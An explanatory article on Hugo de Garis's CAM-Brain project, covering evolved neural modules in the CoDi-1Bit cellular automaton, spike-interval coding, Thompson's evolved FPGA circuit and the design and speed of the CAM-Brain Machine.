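# The CAM-Brain Project and Hugo de Garis's Artilect War Forecast

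## What was the CAM-Brain project, and what ideas did it start from?

The CAM-Brain project was an attempt to build an artificial brain from neural circuits that a computer had evolved. It ran from 1993 to 2001 under Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who had studied theoretical physics before turning to artificial intelligence. By "artificial brain" he meant tens of thousands of small evolved circuits, which he called modules, connected according to a human-designed plan. He wanted the brain to control a robot kitten, and at one point he promised a billion artificial neurons by 2001. During the same years he warned that machines developed from such work might exterminate humanity, and he forecast a war over whether to build them.

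De Garis began the work in 1993 at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute (ATR), near Kyoto. He finished a first simulation in the summer of 1994, and that autumn his group received a CAM-8, a cellular automata machine from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On Christmas Eve 1996 ATR signed a contract for a faster, purpose-built computer, the CAM-Brain Machine. Its builder was Michael Korkin, founder and president of Genobyte, a small firm with a basement office in Boulder, Colorado, according to the profile *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*. In *FYI:GANN*, Leitl (1997) forwarded a message to a mailing list in which de Garis announced a prototype for that summer. The full machine was still unfinished in January 1999, according to Bioprocess Online's *Robotic Brains Brewing At Academic, R&D Labs* (1999), and ATR received it later that year. In February 2000 de Garis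 moved to Starlab, a blue-skies research institute in Brussels, which bought its own machine. According to *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, he stayed until June 2001, when Starlab's bankruptcy ended the project.

### The basic concepts

An artificial neuron is a crude imitation of a nerve cell, in software or electronics. It receives signals from other neurons, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and sends out a signal that depends on the total. Suppose two signals of strength 1 arrive through weights of 0.6 and −0.4. The total is 0.2, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.5 does not fire. If the second weight were 0, the total would be 0.6 and the neuron would fire. A network's behavior therefore depends on its weights and its wiring, and the hard part of building one is finding weights and wiring that work well.

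A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which holds a state, usually written as a number. All the cells update together at every tick of a clock, and a fixed table of rules determines each cell's new state from its current state and those of its nearest neighbours. The project's main early description, *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (de Garis, 1996), includes a rule that changes a cell from state 1 to state 5 when its four neighbours are in states 2, 2, 2 and 5. With a few such rules, a 5 travels along a row of 1s, one cell per tick, much as a pulse travels along a nerve fibre, which allows the grid to hold a neural network.

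A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuit can be changed after it leaves the factory, unlike the circuits of most chips. Adrian Thompson's *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* (1995) describes a typical FPGA as an array of hundreds of blocks that can perform various logic functions, connected by wires. Electronic switches determine what each block does and which wires reach it, and the bits in a memory on the chip set the switches. Writing new bits into that memory changes the circuit. For a block with two on-off inputs, four bits are enough to select its function, because only 2⁴ = 16 such functions exist.

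A genetic algorithm is a search that imitates breeding, and those four bits are enough for an example worked by hand. Suppose we want the function "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The right outputs for the input pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the perfect string is 0110. The algorithm is given only each candidate's score (its "fitness"), not the perfect string. The score here is the number of input pairs for which the candidate gives the right output. The algorithm starts from four random strings, keeps the best two and breeds the next four from them.

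| First generation | Score | Second generation | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0100 | 3 | 0100 | unchanged copy of the best string | 3 |
| 0011 | 2 | 0111 | first half of 0100, second half of 0011 | 3 |
| 1011 | 1 | 0000 | first half of 0011, second half of 0100 | 2 |
| 1001 | 0 | 1100 | mutation: 0100 with its first bit flipped | 2 |

The average score has risen from 1.5 to 2.5. If a mutation in the third generation flips the last bit of 0111, the result is 0110, which scores 4, and the search is over. The earlier mutation lowered the score, as most do. De Garis wrote in Times Higher Education that this happens 99 per cent of the time. With only 16 possible strings, one could have tried them all. The method becomes useful with strings of a thousand bits or more, where there are too many possibilities to try.

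### From LIZZY to the 1993 plan

De Garis received his doctorate in Brussels in January 1992 for work on evolving neural networks. The main product of this work was LIZZY, a four-legged animal simulated on a Macintosh. Separate evolved networks made LIZZY walk straight, turn left, turn right, peck at food or mate. De Garis explains that each network's outputs varied over time and set the angles of the leg parts. To switch between behaviours, he fed the outputs of one network into the inputs of the next. He then evolved detectors for the frequency or strength of a signal, and later networks that linked the detectors to behaviours. The finished creature could approach prey and mates, and flee from predators.

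He reports that nearly all his attempts to evolve a network succeeded, and he began to think about much larger artificial nervous systems. But each module he added slowed the animal down on the screen. Evolution made the problem worse, because a genetic algorithm has to test every candidate in every generation. When he later simulated the first version of CAM-Brain on a workstation, growing and testing a single network of four neurons took 6.6 minutes. At that rate, evolving such a network with ten candidates over a hundred generations would take 110 hours, or about four and a half days.

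De Garis had already proposed a remedy in his 1991 paper *Genetic programming artificial nervous systems artificial embryos and embryological electronics*, which predicted special hardware, "Darwin Machines", that would grow and test electronic circuits. The following year he held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Japanese government's Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba. After several brainstorming sessions with colleagues in electrical engineering, he realised that suitable chips were already on the market. If software can rewire an FPGA, a genetic algorithm can treat the configuration bits as its strings, rewire the chip for each candidate and measure the resulting circuit's performance. He called this evolvable hardware.

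Evolvable hardware was in its infancy in 1993, so de Garis compromised and planned to grow his networks inside a cellular automaton instead. The cell states could be stored in ordinary computer memory, which was cheap, and machines such as the CAM-8 could update them quickly. In a 1994 article on the project, de Garis set the goal of building, by 2001, a brain of thousands of modules that could control about a thousand behaviours in a robot kitten. The project adopted FPGAs only later, with Korkin's machine.

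### Evolutionary engineering

De Garis chose to evolve the circuits because he thought a brain with billions of neurons was probably too complex for people to design. He argued that a genetic algorithm avoids this problem because it uses only the score. As long as the scores keep rising, the internal complexity of the evolving system is irrelevant, a property he called "complexity independence". People could then build things that they could neither design nor understand. He named the programme "evolutionary engineering", defined it as the art of using evolutionary algorithms to build complex systems, and expected it to underlie most technologies of the 21st century. He conceded that it "may not be good science", since its products tend to be black boxes.

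The method depends on scores continuing to rise. In the worked example they could, because each correct output earned a point. If a perfect string had scored 1 and anything else 0, all four starting strings would have scored 0, and the algorithm would have had no basis for choosing among them. Scoring a brain is much harder, because no one knows how to rate a random network of a million neurons on its potential as a kitten's brain.

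The project's solution was to divide the work between two human roles. An "evolutionary engineer" would specify each module's function and evolve it separately, and a "brain architect" would decide how to connect the modules. This was a sensible way to get usable scores, but it weakened the original argument considerably. Evolution spared people from designing the inside of each module, but a person still had to design the organisation of the whole brain, which was supposed to be beyond human design. In 1996 de Garis was still unsure whether to evolve modules one at a time and freeze them, or to evolve them together. He described his philosophy as "first build the tool, and then play with it".

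### Evolution in simulation and on a chip

When electronic circuits are evolved, the candidates can be tested in two ways. In extrinsic evolution, a program simulates every candidate, and only the final winner goes onto a real chip. In intrinsic evolution, every candidate goes onto the chip and is scored by measuring what the chip does. Thompson, who worked at the University of Sussex, credits both terms to de Garis, but Thompson himself showed how different the results can be.

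Thompson's experiment used a 10-by-10-cell corner of an FPGA. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes it in detail. The circuit had to tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock or a few timing components, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task was impossible without them. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to use only its cells to distinguish periods about a hundred thousand times longer.

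The algorithm began with 50 random strings of 1,800 configuration bits. It loaded each string onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order, while an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

score = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so the circuit could use 5 volts for either tone. Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that just passed its input to its output would score zero. With both constants at 1, these useless circuits scored slightly higher than the others, and the search got stuck on them. An earlier score, which registered only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, failed altogether. So even for a circuit of a hundred cells, success depended on a person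 finding a score that rewarded very small improvements.

The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever it received. After 220 generations the best one was mostly copying its input. By generation 3,500 the behaviour looked perfect on the oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

Thompson then looked for cells that he could hold at a constant value without affecting the behaviour. Only 32 of the hundred cells mattered. A few of those 32 had no connected path to the output, yet performance suffered when he held them constant. He suggested that they acted on their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. A simulation built from ideal logic gates would not include these effects, so extrinsic evolution could not have found this circuit.

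The circuit was also delicate. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C the chip had experienced during the run, and less well outside it. When Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, but another hundred generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

An artificial brain of the kind de Garis wanted could hardly use circuits like this. He needed to evolve a module, store it in memory and run it alongside thousands of others, and it had to behave identically each time. The CAM-Brain Machine therefore used its FPGAs to run a cellular automaton with fixed rules, as de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara explain in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*. The quirks of the silicon played no part. This is close to the approach Thompson contrasted with his own, the use of hardware as "a fast implementation of an idealised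 simulation". The project gained speed from the chips, and its builders put a complete run of the genetic algorithm at about one second.

### Did de Garis found the field?

De Garis made large claims for himself. A biography that the Krasnow Institute at George Mason University published for one of his seminars calls him the creator of several research fields. It says he was the first to evolve neural network dynamics, in 1989, and credits him with evolvable hardware in 1992 and artificial brains in 1993. Journalists repeated the claim about evolvable hardware, which Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* describes simply as an idea de Garis had in 1992.

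The publication dates give some support to the claim about neural dynamics. De Garis's papers on a pair of evolved walking legs appeared in 1990, a year before a technical report by Randall Beer and John Gallagher on much the same subject.

More people have a claim to the idea of evolvable hardware. Zhen-Qiu Ning, Ton Mouthaan and Hans Wallinga published a "simulated evolution" approach to the synthesis of analogue circuits in 1991, so the general idea of breeding circuits was in print before the summer of 1992. De Garis proposed doing it on a reprogrammable chip. His obvious rival for that idea is Tetsuya Higuchi, whose group worked at the Electrotechnical Laboratory, where de Garis spent 1992. Their work was not independent, since a paper on evolving hardware from a conference that year lists Higuchi as first author and de Garis as fifth, and its subtitle contains de Garis's phrase "Darwin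 Machine". That suggests real influence, but it doesn't settle who had the idea first, and the only source for the summer 1992 date is de Garis himself.

Higuchi's group later built working devices. Kajitani, Hoshino and colleagues (1999) reported in *An Evolvable Hardware Chip and Its Application as a Multi-Function Prosthetic Hand* a chip that used a genetic algorithm to adapt its own circuits to control an artificial hand. Thompson claimed the first intrinsically evolved FPGA configuration. De Garis probably deserves to be counted among the founders because he made an early, clear proposal and supplied much of the vocabulary. He was not the first to make it work, since Thompson published his result in 1996, before ATR had signed the contract for an FPGA machine.

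## How did a neural circuit grow and evolve in the project's model?

The project grew its modules in a cellular automaton called CoDi-1Bit. "CoDi" is short for "collect and distribute", because some cells collect signals and carry them to a neuron, and others distribute the neuron's output. "1Bit" means each signal is a single 0 or 1. The project tested each candidate in two phases. In the growth phase, a network grew inside a block of cells according to the candidate's bit string, which the project called its chromosome. In the signalling phase, 0s and 1s passed through the finished network and the computer scored the output.

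### The cube and its cells

The block is a cube with 24 cells along each edge, or 13,824 cells in all. Each cell has six neighbours, one on each face. Opposite sides of the cube connect, so a branch that grows out through the top comes back in at the bottom. Cells come in four types.

| Type | Inputs | Outputs | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | none | none | Does nothing until a growth signal turns it into a dendrite or axon cell |
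| Neuron | 5 | 1 | Adds up incoming signals and fires above a threshold |
| Dendrite | 5 | 1 | Combines signals from its neighbours and passes the result towards its neuron |
| Axon | 1 | 5 | Copies its neuron's output to its neighbours |

The model allows one neuron in each group of 2 × 2 × 3 cells, so a cube of 13,824 cells has 1,152 possible sites. In the simulations reported in *CoDi Technique*, Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues (1999) placed neurons only in cells whose x coordinate was a multiple of 3 and whose y and z coordinates were even. Even with a neuron at every site, eleven-twelfths of the cells are left for wiring.

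### How the wiring grows

At the start, the cube contains neurons at some of the sites, chosen at random, and every other cell is blank. Each cell also holds a six-bit growth instruction from the chromosome, with one bit for each face. A 1 lets growth continue through that face and a 0 stops it. If a growth signal enters a cell from the west, the branch grows straight on if only the east bit is 1, turns if only the north bit is 1, and splits into a T if the up and down bits are both 1. Six 0s block it completely.

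Each neuron keeps sending growth signals to its neighbours, alternating between "grow dendrite" and "grow axon". It sends the "grow dendrite" signals through the faces that will later receive input and the "grow axon" signals through the face that will later send output. A blank cell that receives a "grow axon" signal becomes an axon cell and passes the signal on through the faces that its own instruction selects. The blank cells beyond those faces then do the same. Dendrites spread in the same way, and two branching trees form around each neuron.

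A newly grown cell stores the direction from which its first growth signal came, and from then on accepts growth signals only from that direction. This rule keeps the trees apart, so that every axon or dendrite cell belongs to exactly one neuron. Once growth is over, an axon cell takes its input from the neighbour in the stored direction, and a dendrite cell sends its output to the neighbour in that direction.

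McLennan (1999), in *Building Artificial Brains*, a student's overview of the project, explains that synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, form where the growing trails meet. If an axon cell of one neuron lies next to a dendrite cell of another, signals can cross from the first to the second. The model has no separate component for a synapse and no adjustable weights such as 0.6 or −0.4. Two neurons may touch in several places, and the number of contacts determines how strongly one affects the other.

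### What the chromosome contains

In the specification by de Garis and colleagues, the chromosome is 91,008 bits long. The 13,824 cells, at six bits each, account for 82,944 of those bits. The remaining 8,064 bits are exactly seven for each of the 1,152 neuron sites.

The seven bits probably describe the neurons. According to de Garis and colleagues, the memory that holds the chromosome also stores the neurons' locations, orientations and "synaptic masks", which presumably determine whether each input adds to the neuron's total or subtracts from it. They don't say how many bits each item takes, and the numbers don't quite fit their description. A neuron with one output, which can face in six directions, and five inputs, each positive or negative, has 6 × 2⁵ = 192 possible settings. An empty site brings the total to 193, but seven bits can distinguish only 128.

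Buller and colleagues define the neuron differently, with two output faces and at most four inputs. If the two outputs always lie on opposite faces, there are 3 × 2⁴ = 48 settings, or 49 counting the empty site, so seven bits are more than enough to encode them. The chromosome may have worked this way, but that is only an inference from the arithmetic.

There are 2⁹¹⁰⁰⁸ possible chromosomes, a number with more than 27,000 digits, and a run of the genetic algorithm tests at most 60,000 of them. Still, de Garis and colleagues got good results in about 100 generations in some of their simulations. They suggested that so many chromosomes solve a given problem that the search soon finds one. This is plausible because a cell's instruction has no effect if no growth signal reaches the cell, so a great many different chromosomes grow into the same network.

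### How signals move through the finished network

When growth ends, the cell types stay fixed and the signalling phase begins. The 1s, which the project called spikes, enter at chosen points on the surface of the cube and move one cell per tick. A spike therefore takes about 20 ticks to travel through a connection 20 cells long. The shape of the trees determines both where signals go and when they arrive, so evolution can change the timing by changing the growth instructions.

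The neuron keeps its running total in a four-bit accumulator, which can hold 16 different values. Each incoming spike adds 1 if the input is excitatory and subtracts 1 if it is inhibitory. The neuron fires when the total exceeds a threshold, which was 1 in the simulations by Buller and colleagues. In a neuron with two excitatory inputs, A and B, and an inhibitory input, C, a spike from A raises the total from 0 to 1, which does not exceed the threshold. If C fires at the next tick, the total falls back to 0. If A and B both fire instead, the total reaches 3, the neuron fires, and the total returns to 0.

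Between spikes, the total carries over from one tick to the next if it is between −7 and 1. If it falls to −8 or below, it also returns to 0. Very strong inhibition can therefore cancel itself. For example, one more inhibitory spike resets a neuron at −7 to 0, which brings it closer to firing.

Dendrite cells follow a simpler rule. In the model that de Garis and colleagues describe, a dendrite cell applies "exclusive or" (XOR) to its five inputs, so it outputs a 1 only if an odd number of them are 1. Two spikes that arrive together therefore cancel out, while three come out as one. Buller and colleagues use OR instead, so any number of simultaneous spikes comes out as one. A chromosome that produces a working module under one rule might fail under the other. Under both rules a dendrite cell can output only one bit, so the neuron cannot register how many spikes met along a branch.

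### Turning spikes into a varying signal

A module outputs a string of bits such as 1101001, known as a spike train. A robot's motors and sensors work with quantities that vary over time, so the project needed a way to read numbers from the bits. De Garis and colleagues rejected the obvious method, counting the spikes in a fixed window of time, as too slow because they expected to stack modules 20 or 30 layers deep. With a window of 50 ticks, for example, 20 layers would add a delay of 1,000 ticks. They worried that the robot kitten might react many seconds after someone waved a finger in front of its eye.

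The researchers also tried counting how many output neurons fired at the same tick. This gave a number immediately, but the numbers fluctuated too much. They settled on spike interval information coding, which gives a number at every tick and takes recent spikes into account.

The method is a convolution. Each spike starts the same fixed series of numbers, called a filter, and where the series from different spikes overlap, they add up. In symbols, the output at tick t is

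y(t) = f(0)·s(t) + f(1)·s(t − 1) + f(2)·s(t − 2) + …

where s is the spike train, made up of 0s and 1s, and f is the filter. According to McLennan, a genetic algorithm had found the project's actual filter. De Garis and colleagues explain the method with a shorter one, {1, 4, 9, 5, −2}, and the train 1101001, whose spikes fall at ticks 0, 1, 3 and 6.

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
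|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike at 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | | | | |
| Spike at 1 | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | | | |
| Spike at 3 | | | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | |
| Spike at 6 | | | | | | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | 13 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 | −2 |

At tick 3, for instance, the spikes at 0, 1 and 3 contribute 5, 9 and 1, which add up to 15. The spacing of spikes affects the result because close spikes reinforce each other. With this filter, two adjacent spikes peak at 14, while two spikes five ticks apart never exceed 9.

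### Turning a signal back into spikes

The project also needed the reverse conversion, because the varying signal from a camera or touch sensor has to become a spike train before a module can use it. The conversion also made modules easier to specify, since people could draw the input and output as curves and ignore the bits.

The group used the Hough Spiker Algorithm, which Spikify's software documentation page *Deconvolution* credits to Hough and colleagues in 1999. At each tick, the algorithm places the filter against the next few values of the signal. If no filter value is larger than the signal value next to it, there must have been a spike, so the algorithm writes a 1 and subtracts the filter from the signal. Otherwise it writes a 0 and leaves the signal unchanged. It then moves forward one tick. The first four steps for the example signal are as follows.

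| Tick | Next five values of the remaining signal | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 5, 13, 15, 7 | 1, 4, 9, 5, −2 | Fits: write 1 and subtract |
| 1 | 1, 4, 10, 9, 7 | 1, 4, 9, 5, −2 | Fits: write 1 and subtract |
| 2 | 0, 1, 4, 9, 6 | 1, 4, 9, 5, −2 | Does not fit, since 1 is larger than 0: write 0 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 9, 6, 2 | 1, 4, 9, 5, −2 | Fits: write 1 and subtract |

The first subtraction leaves 0, 1, 4, 10 and 9 in the first five places and the rest of the signal unchanged. Moving forward one tick gives the values in the next row. After tick 3, the algorithm finds no spike at tick 4 or 5, then finds one at tick 6. The last subtraction leaves only zeros, and the result is the original train, 1101001.

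De Garis and colleagues state the condition as "less than", but their example works only with "less than or equal to", because the first filter value and the first signal value are both 1. Spikify's *Hough Spiker (HSA) Encoding* gives the corrected condition and warns that the algorithm fails if the filter contains negative values. The −2 in the example does no harm because it comes last, so when the algorithm tests for a spike, the −2 from any later spike falls beyond the five values it compares. A negative value earlier in the filter could lower one of those five signal values and hide a real spike.

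The example is also easy because its signal came from a spike train. An arbitrary curve may not match any train exactly. When de Garis and colleagues converted one such curve into spikes and back, the result differed from the original by only about 2 per cent. They found that the algorithm worked well if the signal stayed well above zero and didn't change too quickly, and suggested adding a constant to signals that came too close to zero. Benjamin Schrauwen and Jan Van Campenhout published a more robust and accurate version of the algorithm in 2003.

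De Garis and colleagues acknowledged that an accurate conversion does not guarantee that a module can produce the right spikes. Evolution still had to produce a network whose output, after convolution, followed the desired curve.

### The evolutionary loop

To evolve a module, the genetic algorithm started with 30 to 100 random chromosomes and ran for 200 to 600 generations. In one simulated run, the mutation rate was 0.005 per bit, or about 455 flipped bits per child for a full-length chromosome. McLennan reports that fitness typically rose by about 1 per cent per generation.

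The largest run involved 60,000 candidates (100 × 600). De Garis and colleagues allowed each candidate up to 1,000 updates of the whole 13,824-cell cube, so evolving a single module could require about 829 billion cell updates. This took the CAM-8 up to 69 minutes. At that rate, the 10,000 modules that the group considered enough for a simple "insect-like" brain would have taken about 500 days of continuous running. Buller and colleagues thank anonymous volunteers from the Gdansk Artificial Brain Research Initiative, who ran hundreds of module evolutions on their home PCs.

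### How a module earned its score

The score compared the module's output with a target that a person had specified. During the signalling phase, the fitness unit of the CAM-Brain Machine converted the output spikes into a varying signal, measured its distance from the target signal at every tick and added up the distances:

error = Σ | output(t) − target(t) |

A smaller error meant a fitter module. The convolution also made the score more informative, because the error depended on how far a misplaced spike was from where it should have been. With the five-number filter, a spike that arrives one tick late adds 22 to the error, while one that arrives five or more ticks late adds 42. A direct comparison of the bits would count two errors in both cases, one where the spike should have been and one where it was. Thompson's search had needed gradations of this kind. The short filter isn't ideal,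 because leaving the spike out altogether adds only 21. A longer and smoother filter would favour near misses more clearly.

Buller and colleagues did compare the bits directly when they measured the quality of their simulated modules. For each test, they counted the ticks at which the output differed from the target, divided by the length of the train and subtracted the result from 1, so two wrong bits in a train of 40 give 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. They then averaged the scores over all outputs and tests. They began counting only after a set delay, 20 or 30 ticks in their examples, so the time signals took to cross the cube did not lower the score. A module that never fires can still score high on this measure, getting 0.9 if only a tenth of the target consists of spikes.

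Many tasks need more than one test. If a module is meant to recognise a pattern but is tested only on that pattern, evolution may produce a module that responds to everything. The machine therefore ran several tests on the same network and added up the partial scores. De Garis and colleagues called this "Dagwooding", after a comic-strip character known for his multilayer sandwiches. In their example, a module should produce a high output for two patterns and a low output for four. If each pattern were shown for the same time, a module whose output was always low would be right for two-thirds of the run. They proposed showing the two high-output patterns for longer, so that the high and low periods took up about the same total time.

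Between tests, the machine cleared all signals from the network. Without this step, activity from one test could affect the next, because spikes can circulate in a loop of neurons long after the input stops.

Such loops might also serve as a memory. McLennan stresses that the networks do not learn, since their wiring is fixed after growth, and the group had long assumed the same. In December 1998, however, de Garis and colleagues proposed, but had not yet run, a test modelled on Pavlov's dogs. A module would have one input for "meat" and one for "bell", and should respond strongly to meat alone and weakly to the bell alone. The machine would then present both together, followed by the bell alone, without clearing the signals in between. This time the bell should produce a strong response.

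### Why the signals shrank to one bit

The project's earlier model used eight-bit signals, which can carry any of 256 values at each tick. The signals were easy to interpret, but the wiring and logic in each cell had to handle all eight bits, and the FPGAs available at the time could not hold enough cells that complex. The group wanted to run the model directly on the chips, at about 500 times the speed of the CAM-8, so it had to simplify the model and use one-bit signals.

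De Garis and colleagues called the restriction to one-bit signals "rather severe", although they pointed out that real nerve fibres also send all-or-nothing spikes. They feared a loss of evolvability, meaning that a desired function might be harder to evolve, and said that later machines might return to signals of several bits. They didn't explain the link in detail, but one possible reason is that one-bit signals make gradual improvement harder. A small change to the wiring can move an eight-bit signal from 100 to 101 and improve the score slightly, but a one-bit signal can only appear, disappear or move in time, so the same change may have a large effect on the output or none.

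Spike interval coding partly made up for this, as its designers claimed, because it let people specify a module's inputs and outputs as smooth curves. Inside the module, though, every axon and dendrite still carried one bit at a time. De Garis and colleagues also overestimated how much information the coding could carry. They put it at about 72 bytes for a train of 288 bits, but 288 bits can hold at most 36 bytes. Buller and colleagues gave a much lower figure of about 5 bytes for 120 bits, or a third of a bit per tick.

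The group tested evolvability in software before the machine existed. In June 1997, de Garis wrote in *Maximizing Evolution Speed & CAM-Brain Machine* that the simulations were "looking good", and McLennan later described the evolved test modules as performing excellently. These results showed that one-bit modules could evolve to perform some small tasks. To find out how much harder the search had become than with eight bits, the group would have had to evolve the same functions in both models. In the project's final year, de Garis, Buller and colleagues (2001) reported some of the first tests on the finished hardware in *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)*.

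## How did the CAM-Brain Machine work, and what kind of brain could it hold?

The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM) was a special-purpose computer that could evolve single modules and then run thousands of them together as an artificial brain. Until it arrived, the group used the CAM-8 from MIT, which was too slow for either job.

### Why the CAM-8 was too slow

The CAM-8 kept a cellular automaton in ordinary memory chips. Margolus (1993) explains in *CAM-8* that the machine read the 16 bits that described a cell, looked up the new value in a table and wrote it back. Users could change the rules by loading a new table. This flexibility suited the project's older neural model, which needed more than 60,000 rules in three dimensions, as de Garis and Korkin report in *An artificial brain* (2001).

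Evolution was slow because each processor updated the cells in its share of the grid one at a time. A machine with eight processors performed about 200 million cell updates per second, so one module could take 69 minutes to evolve and 10,000 modules about 500 days.

Running a finished brain was just as hard. Ten thousand modules contain 138 million cells, so the CAM-8 could update the whole brain only 1.4 times per second. De Garis and colleagues estimated that controlling a robot in real time would require 50 to 100 updates of every module, 10 to 20 times a second, or 500 to 2,000 updates per second. The 500-fold speed-up they were aiming for would give about 700.

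### A circuit for every cell

Margolus acknowledged that a fully parallel machine, with hardware for every cell, would be vastly faster than the CAM-8. The CBM was fully parallel, but only for a grid the size of one module. Each of that grid's 13,824 cells had its own circuit, and they all updated on the same clock tick.

The circuits occupied 72 Xilinx XC6264 FPGAs. Each chip had 16,384 small logic units and held a block of 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 cells, which left about 85 logic units per cell. Arranged 6 × 4 × 3, the 72 blocks make a cube with 24 cells along each edge.

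A block of that shape has 208 cell faces on its surface, so each chip needed 208 connections to its neighbours. With eight-bit signals sent in parallel, it would have needed 1,664. The one-bit model reduced the wiring between chips as well as the logic inside them.

Each chip sat on its own circuit board with 16 megabytes of memory, and all 72 boards plugged into one large backplane. The machine drew about a kilowatt, and a sensor stopped the clock if a chip grew too hot. De Garis and Korkin explain that the case's curved outer layer represented a slice of human cortex, with the circuit boards in a grey part and the power supply in a white part to match the brain's grey and white matter.

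De Garis and colleagues divide the machine into six blocks. They call a module's chromosome its "genotype" and the network that grows from it its "phenotype".

| Block | Function |
|---|---|
| Cellular automata module | The 72 chips, in which a network grows and carries signals |
| Genotype and phenotype memory | Stores chromosomes during evolution, and finished networks when the brain runs |
| Fitness evaluation unit | Compares a network's output with the target and computes the score |
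| Genetic algorithm unit | Breeds new chromosomes from the best ones |
| Module interconnection memory | Stores the list of connections between modules and the signals that pass between them |
| External interface | Exchanges signals with a robot or another device |

An ordinary PC controlled the machine, which had two modes. In evolution mode it produced one module at a time, and in run mode it operated the whole brain.

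### Evolution mode

During evolution, the memory holds a population of chromosomes. The machine loads one into the cells, and the network grows for several hundred ticks. The fitness unit then feeds test signals into the cube from one buffer and reads the target from another. It adds up the error tick by tick, so the score is ready as soon as the test ends.

The PC reads the scores and selects the best candidates in software, but the chips do the breeding. Each cell has registers that hold its share of two parents and one child. A crossover mask determines which parent supplies each bit, and a mutation mask determines which bits flip. All the cells do this at once, so the machine can produce a 91,008-bit child in nanoseconds.

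De Garis and Korkin's account also helps to explain the chromosome's length. They say that one bit determines whether a site contains a neuron, and that six more, one for each of the neuron's faces, determine whether a signal arriving there adds to the neuron's total or subtracts from it. These account for the seven bits per site that remain after the growth instructions. An encoding of 49 possible settings fits less well, because it would need only six bits.

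### Did it evolve a module in one second?

The fastest clock setting was 11 MHz, or 11 million ticks per second. Since every cell updates at every tick, the speed is

13,824 cells × 11,000,000 ticks per second ≈ 152 billion updates per second

This is about 760 times the speed of the CAM-8. Two slower settings, 8.25 and 9.42 MHz, gave 114 and 130 billion cell updates per second. De Garis and colleagues estimated that one to ten thousand PCs with 400 MHz processors could do the same work. At the higher number, each PC would spend about 26 clock cycles per cell update, which is plausible for an ordinary program.

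The group advertised a complete run of the genetic algorithm in about one second. But the largest run, with 60,000 candidates and 1,000 ticks of testing for each, takes longer:

829 billion updates ÷ 152 billion updates per second ≈ 5.5 seconds

Even this is too low, because the 829 billion updates cover only the signalling phase. If growth takes 300 ticks per candidate, it adds another 1.6 seconds, and the PC also takes time to select the parents.

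The advertised figure probably comes from a smaller run. Leitl (1997), in *"CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)" Contract Signed!*, forwarded a late-1996 note in which the project promised a module "in less than a second" with a population of 100 and about 100 generations. Testing those 10,000 candidates for 1,000 ticks each takes 10 million ticks, or 0.9 seconds at 11 MHz. De Garis, De Penning and colleagues (2001), in *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)*, still gave 100 generations as their example of a complete run.

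The claim was therefore reasonable for a run of that size, but it was wrongly applied to runs of any size. If the machine had to grow and test 60,000 candidates in one second, each would get only 183 ticks, fewer than growth alone requires. De Garis and Korkin's *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (2002) makes the safer claim in its subtitle that the machine evolves a module "in seconds".

Even at the slower speed, the machine removed the bottleneck in evolving modules. At 5.5 seconds each, 10,000 modules would take about 15 hours instead of 500 days, and 32,768 modules would take about two days.

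### How thousands of modules shared the chips

The original design could hold 32,768 modules of up to 1,152 neurons each, or about 37.7 million neurons in total. This upper limit assumes a neuron at every possible site. De Garis and colleagues write elsewhere that a module connects "several hundred" neurons.

The chips hold only one of these modules at a time, and the rest are stored in memory. To run a module, the machine loads the description of its finished network, which sets each cell's type and direction directly, so the network doesn't have to grow again. The machine also loads the spike trains that the module's sources produced in their most recent runs. It then runs the module for 96 ticks and saves up to three output trains of 96 bits each for other modules to use, before loading the next module.

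Unlike the CAM-8, which had shared a processor among many cells, the CBM gave every cell its own circuit, but many modules shared the entire cube.

Loading a new module 100,000 times a second could have wasted most of the machine's time. To avoid this, each cell has a second set of registers, which receives the next module while the current one runs. The published figures suggest that loading could finish just before the current module's turn ends. A turn of 96 ticks lasts 8.7 microseconds at 11 MHz. If 32,768 modules share the 16 megabytes on each board, each module has 512 bytes, which the board can transfer to its chip in 7.8 microseconds.

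A list stores the connections between modules. In De Garis and Korkin's example, one entry connects the second output of module 3102 to the 134th input of module 63195. Any number of entries can refer to the same stored train, so a module can send its output to every other module in the brain. A module can have only a limited number of inputs because each one needs its own entry point on the surface of the cube.

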